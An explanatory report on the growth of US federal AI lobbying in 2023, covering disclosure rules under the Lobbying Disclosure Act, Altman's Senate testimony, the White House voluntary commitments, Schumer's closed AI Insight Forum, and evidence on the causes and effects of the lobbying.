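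It is less clear whether the institute lobbied on catastrophic risk in those years. The bills concern science funding and technological competition, and several fund the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. The institute may have wanted more money for NIST, as Anthropic did, and a group worried about extreme risks could see that as a step towards safety standards. ProPublica's records show that a second team of lobbyists registered for the institute on "artificial intelligence policy issues", which doesn't specify catastrophic risk.

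Lobbying on catastrophic risk in general also predates 2023. The Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk lobbied on the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk*. The entry does not mention AI, so the group would not count as an AI client on that basis, even if its lobbyists raised AI in meetings.

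## How was the lobbying connected to the Altman hearing, the White House commitments and the Senate forum?

OpenAI took part in all three events but reported no lobbying in either quarter. This was possible because the LDA exempts much of what companies tell officials at such events, and because chief executives rarely spend enough time lobbying to count as lobbyists. The events probably encouraged other organisations to lobby by making federal AI rules look more likely, but the filings can't show how much of the growth in lobbying came from any one event.

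### The hearing of 16 May

Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and worried about where the technology was heading. The committee's printed record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that all three wanted regulation but disagreed about what kind.

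When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control, and independent experts would check the results. Altman later told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for future, much more powerful systems, not for what models could do in 2023. By that description, licensing would have placed few immediate burdens on the products OpenAI was already selling.

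Marcus also wanted an agency, at Cabinet level, and a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines before any widespread release. The agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and she would say only "some of them, potentially" about licences.

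None of this was lobbying under the LDA, which exempts testimony. It also exempts the witnesses' later written answers to senators' questions, and the letters and memoranda that other organisations supplied for the hearing record. The Future of Life Institute, the AI developer Stability AI and the technology trade group Chamber of Progress each supplied a letter or memorandum.

Altman also met lawmakers privately. The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (7 June 2023) reported that he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to lawmakers and the Biden administration. The evening before the hearing, he demonstrated ChatGPT and answered questions at a dinner attended by 60 House members. After testifying, he briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee and had dinner with more than a dozen senators. The total includes group dinners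 and meetings from before April, so it is not a count of separate conversations in the second quarter.

The newspaper called this a "lobbying blitz", which is fair in the ordinary sense of "lobbying". Legally, a demonstration of a chatbot may not be a lobbying contact, but Altman's talk with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer about regulatory ideas in early May probably was one. Altman would still have counted as a lobbyist only if lobbying, including preparation, took up 20 percent of his working time for OpenAI over three months, or about 13 working days. His reported visits to Washington that quarter took up far fewer days.

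OpenAI's policy staff, five experts under head of public policy Anna Makanju, could have reached the 20 percent threshold more easily. The New York Times does not report how they divided their time, so it is unclear whether any of them met the test before OpenAI registered in the autumn.

Microsoft, by contrast, had already registered. Its president, Brad Smith, met Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, before testifying at another of the subcommittee's hearings in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023). If they discussed legislation, Microsoft had to include the cost of the meeting in its quarterly total, but it did not have to name Smith unless he met the 20 percent test.

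### The White House commitments

On 21 July, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies pledged to:

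- test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content;
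- publish their systems' capabilities and limitations;
- give priority to research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The pledges in the White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), were narrower than they sound. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The text contains no penalties, and the companies meant to keep the pledges only until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

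Talks about the commitments could well have been lobbying contacts. White House staff are covered officials, and the U.S. Senate's text of the law defines a lobbying contact broadly enough to include communications about any "program, policy, or position" of the government. A company would seem to have made such a contact if it tried to change the wording of the commitments or influence the executive order the White House was preparing. It would have a better case that it was not lobbying if it only described its own safety tests, and written answers to officials' specific questions were exempt.

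Five of the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft) reported lobbying on AI in the first nine months of the year. Their reported totals may therefore include some of the cost of the talks over those commitments. But a lobbying report can list the White House as a body contacted without mentioning the commitments, and it usually wouldn't name the executives who took part in the talks.

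### The forum of 13 September

Schumer announced the AI Insight Forums in June, arguing that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). He hosted the series with Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans.

The guests at the first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Fortune (2024). News accounts collected in *Topics and Issues*, a page from the credit bureau trade association CDIA, also list Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury. The expected guests also included the president of the AFL-CIO, the head of the Motion Picture Association and the civil rights leader Maya Wiley, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Senate Majority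 Leader Chuck Schumer to hold secret meeting with AI leaders* (2023).

The public and the press could not attend the forum. The four hosts guided the morning discussion, and other senators could not speak or ask questions, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). More than 60 senators still came. In remarks afterwards, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer said that all the guests had raised their hands when he asked whether AI regulation required government involvement. The show of hands was weak evidence of agreement, since Altman and Montgomery had both supported a government role in May but disagreed about whether to create an agency.

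Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that technology billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress should do it in public. She said a hearing would have let senators ask hard questions, sometimes of witnesses under oath. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, called the guests' advice "self-serving" and dismissed the labour and civil rights guests as cover for the executives.

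Rounds replied that the guests competed with one another and held different views, and Young challenged the critics to name who was missing. Bernie Sanders, usually a fierce critic of large corporations, saw nothing wrong with the format. The defenders answered the criticism of the guest list reasonably, but not the criticism of secrecy, because the rivals could have exchanged views in public just as well.

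Warren's word "lobby" may also have been legally accurate. The exemption for testimony covers committees, subcommittees and task forces of Congress. The forum was not a committee meeting, and its schedule, which Axios obtained, distinguished it from "a traditional committee hearing or briefing". It was also not a public proceeding. The exemption for answers to officials' questions covers only written answers. On the most natural reading, an executive who gave senators a company's views on future AI legislation that day made a lobbying contact.

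A lawyer could argue otherwise, for instance that the four hosts amounted to a task force or that general remarks about technology do not concern legislation. The case for exempting the guests' written statements is stronger than for their spoken remarks, either because the statements answered a request or because the Senate later published them.

The practical effect would have been small on either reading. One contact does not make someone a lobbyist, and six hours at a forum is far below 20 percent of an executive's time in a quarter. Registered companies would have had to include the cost of attending in their totals, but readers could not have separated it from the rest.

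### Did the events cause the growth?

The Altman hearing fell exactly in the middle of the second quarter, with 45 days on either side. Quarterly lobbying reports do not date individual contacts, so a client that first mentioned AI in that quarter could have started lobbying on it in early April or late June. Senator Alex Padilla went back and forth that day between the Altman hearing and a Homeland Security Committee hearing on the use of AI in government.

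More than half of the six-month rise in AI clients, 106 of 194, came in the second quarter, before the White House commitments and the Senate forum. New lobbying by the participants can't explain much of the rest. The 15 signatories and the forum's guests, fewer than two dozen, total fewer than 40 even with duplicates included, and several of their organisations had lobbied on AI for years. If the events contributed to the rise, they did so mostly by influencing organisations that did not take part.

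The most obvious alternative cause is public attention after ChatGPT. Joel Richard, who runs the technology practice at the lobbying firm Invariant, told Bloomberg Government that "the ChatGPT moment was real for a lot of folks". But just over 30 organisations took up AI lobbying in the two quarters to March, and the steep rise came after that. Public attention may have taken time to affect lobbying budgets. It may also have increased lobbying indirectly, by prompting Congress to act. Hawley said at the May hearing that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the public had not yet noticed the technology.

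The prospect of legislation fits the timing better. Blumenthal opened the hearing by calling it the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI", and Senator Chris Coons announced hearings on AI and intellectual property for June and July. These plans gave publishers, record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce a reason to lobby before there was a bill to name. By mid-September, the Senate had held around a dozen hearings on AI. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Henshall that the scale at which Congress was writing bills was "driving a lot of this engagement".

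The coming executive order could have added to the growth in lobbying in the third quarter, but probably not much in the second. The White House said on 21 July that it was developing the order, and Biden promised executive action "in the weeks ahead" in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). More lobbyists approached the White House that year, but the increase can't be dated closely enough to show whether the order contributed.

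Lobbying firms also had a reason to persuade clients that they needed help with AI. For example, the law firm Mintz and its government affairs affiliate sent clients and friends a weekly bulletin on AI in Washington, and devoted one issue, *Leader Schumer Holds the Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023), to the forum. Such a bulletin may create demand for lobbying or simply respond to it. If firms' marketing had driven the growth, new AI clients should have relied unusually heavily on outside firms, but OpenSecrets' quarterly counts do not separate clients that used outside firms from those with in-house lobbyists.

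Some of the growth may be older work under a new name. About two years later, Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that anyone who had lobbied on technology policy had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. Better evidence for 2023 comes from two congressional staffers, who told Henshall that they had met roughly as many lobbyists as before but that AI came up much more often. This suggests that many existing lobbyists did more than relabel their work and added AI to their meetings, even if that took little extra time or money.

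The evidence suggests that the main cause of the lobbying was the prospect of federal rules, which ChatGPT had prompted. The hearing, the commitments and the forum were the most visible signs that rules might be coming, so they probably contributed. OpenAI hired registered lobbyists only after all three events. They included Schumer's former chief counsel Reggie Babin, at the law firm Akin, from 21 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on ‘Hard’ Regulation Task* (2023).

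### What did the lobbying achieve?

Congressional staffers and nonprofit advocates told Henshall that companies that supported regulation in public tended to ask for light or voluntary rules in private. One staffer said that technology companies would "push back" on anything mandatory. These sources were few and mostly anonymous, and some of the advocates were competing with the companies for influence. The public and private positions can be consistent, because a company can sincerely support licensing for future systems while opposing a particular duty that would apply to its products next year.

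Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that Altman's proposals, which included licensing, could benefit established AI companies. Kaushik said that most companies tried to help with national security and competitiveness while also considering their profits.

By 2024, lobbyists were describing much of their work as education. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist for the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called it "the primary thing that we do" in an Associated Press story. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which wanted more attention to AI's dangers, also used this approach. He said it builds trust because the lobbyist is not asking for a vote on a bill. But the briefings were not neutral. Representative Don Beyer said the constant theme was "don't do what the EU has done", referring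 to the EU's AI Act.

Lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press that the campaign had succeeded, because no bill to regulate AI had advanced. As of January 2024, neither chamber had voted on any AI bill from 2023, according to OpenSecrets. This is consistent with successful lobbying against regulation, particularly if companies preferred the voluntary commitments. Those companies would have needed only delay, since nothing binding would replace the pledges until Congress or an agency acted.

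Congress also usually fails to pass legislation. Coons pointed out at the May hearing that Congress had not passed a data privacy law even though industry had been asking for one. The CREATE AI Act, which would have paid for research infrastructure and had support from Anthropic and Stanford, did not get a vote in 2023 either. If corporate opposition were the main obstacle, bills that companies wanted should have done better.

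Ordinary deadlock in Congress is enough to explain the lack of votes on AI bills in 2023, though lobbying may have contributed. Stronger evidence of influence would be a bill that lost clauses or sponsors after companies objected, but neither Henshall nor the Associated Press describes one from that year.

There is better evidence that companies influenced a proposal. Blumenthal said testimony from witnesses like Smith had helped inform the framework he and Hawley released on 8 September. The framework's licensing body for advanced AI resembles the agency Altman proposed in May. Marcus had also asked for an agency, so the idea was not OpenAI's alone. The LDA exempts such testimony from disclosure, so any influence Altman had on the framework by testifying did not have to be reported.

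### Influence outside the filings

The July commitments included a promise to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards and to "engage closely with governments". The Frontier Model Forum fits this description, and it did not plan to lobby. It could still affect policy without lobbying, because published standards and comments in public proceedings do not count as lobbying contacts. Private advice to a senator's staff on a draft bill probably would.

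Open Philanthropy was also funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to a Politico investigation summarised by Lazzaro (2023) in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The grantmaker had billionaire backers and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue, and Blumenthal had one who had come directly from OpenAI.

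A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. The LDA treats anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee" of a member of Congress as a covered official, so others could lobby the fellows. Lobbying reports would not normally include a fellow's advice to the senator they worked for.

Critics called the arrangement a conflict of interest. They feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies immediately. Lazzaro does not include a reply from Open Philanthropy. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework came partly from an office with one of these fellows, but it does not fit this fear well. Along with oversight of advanced models, it would let people sue AI companies over privacy breaches and civil rights violations, require labels on AI-generated content and limit children's exposure to generative AI.
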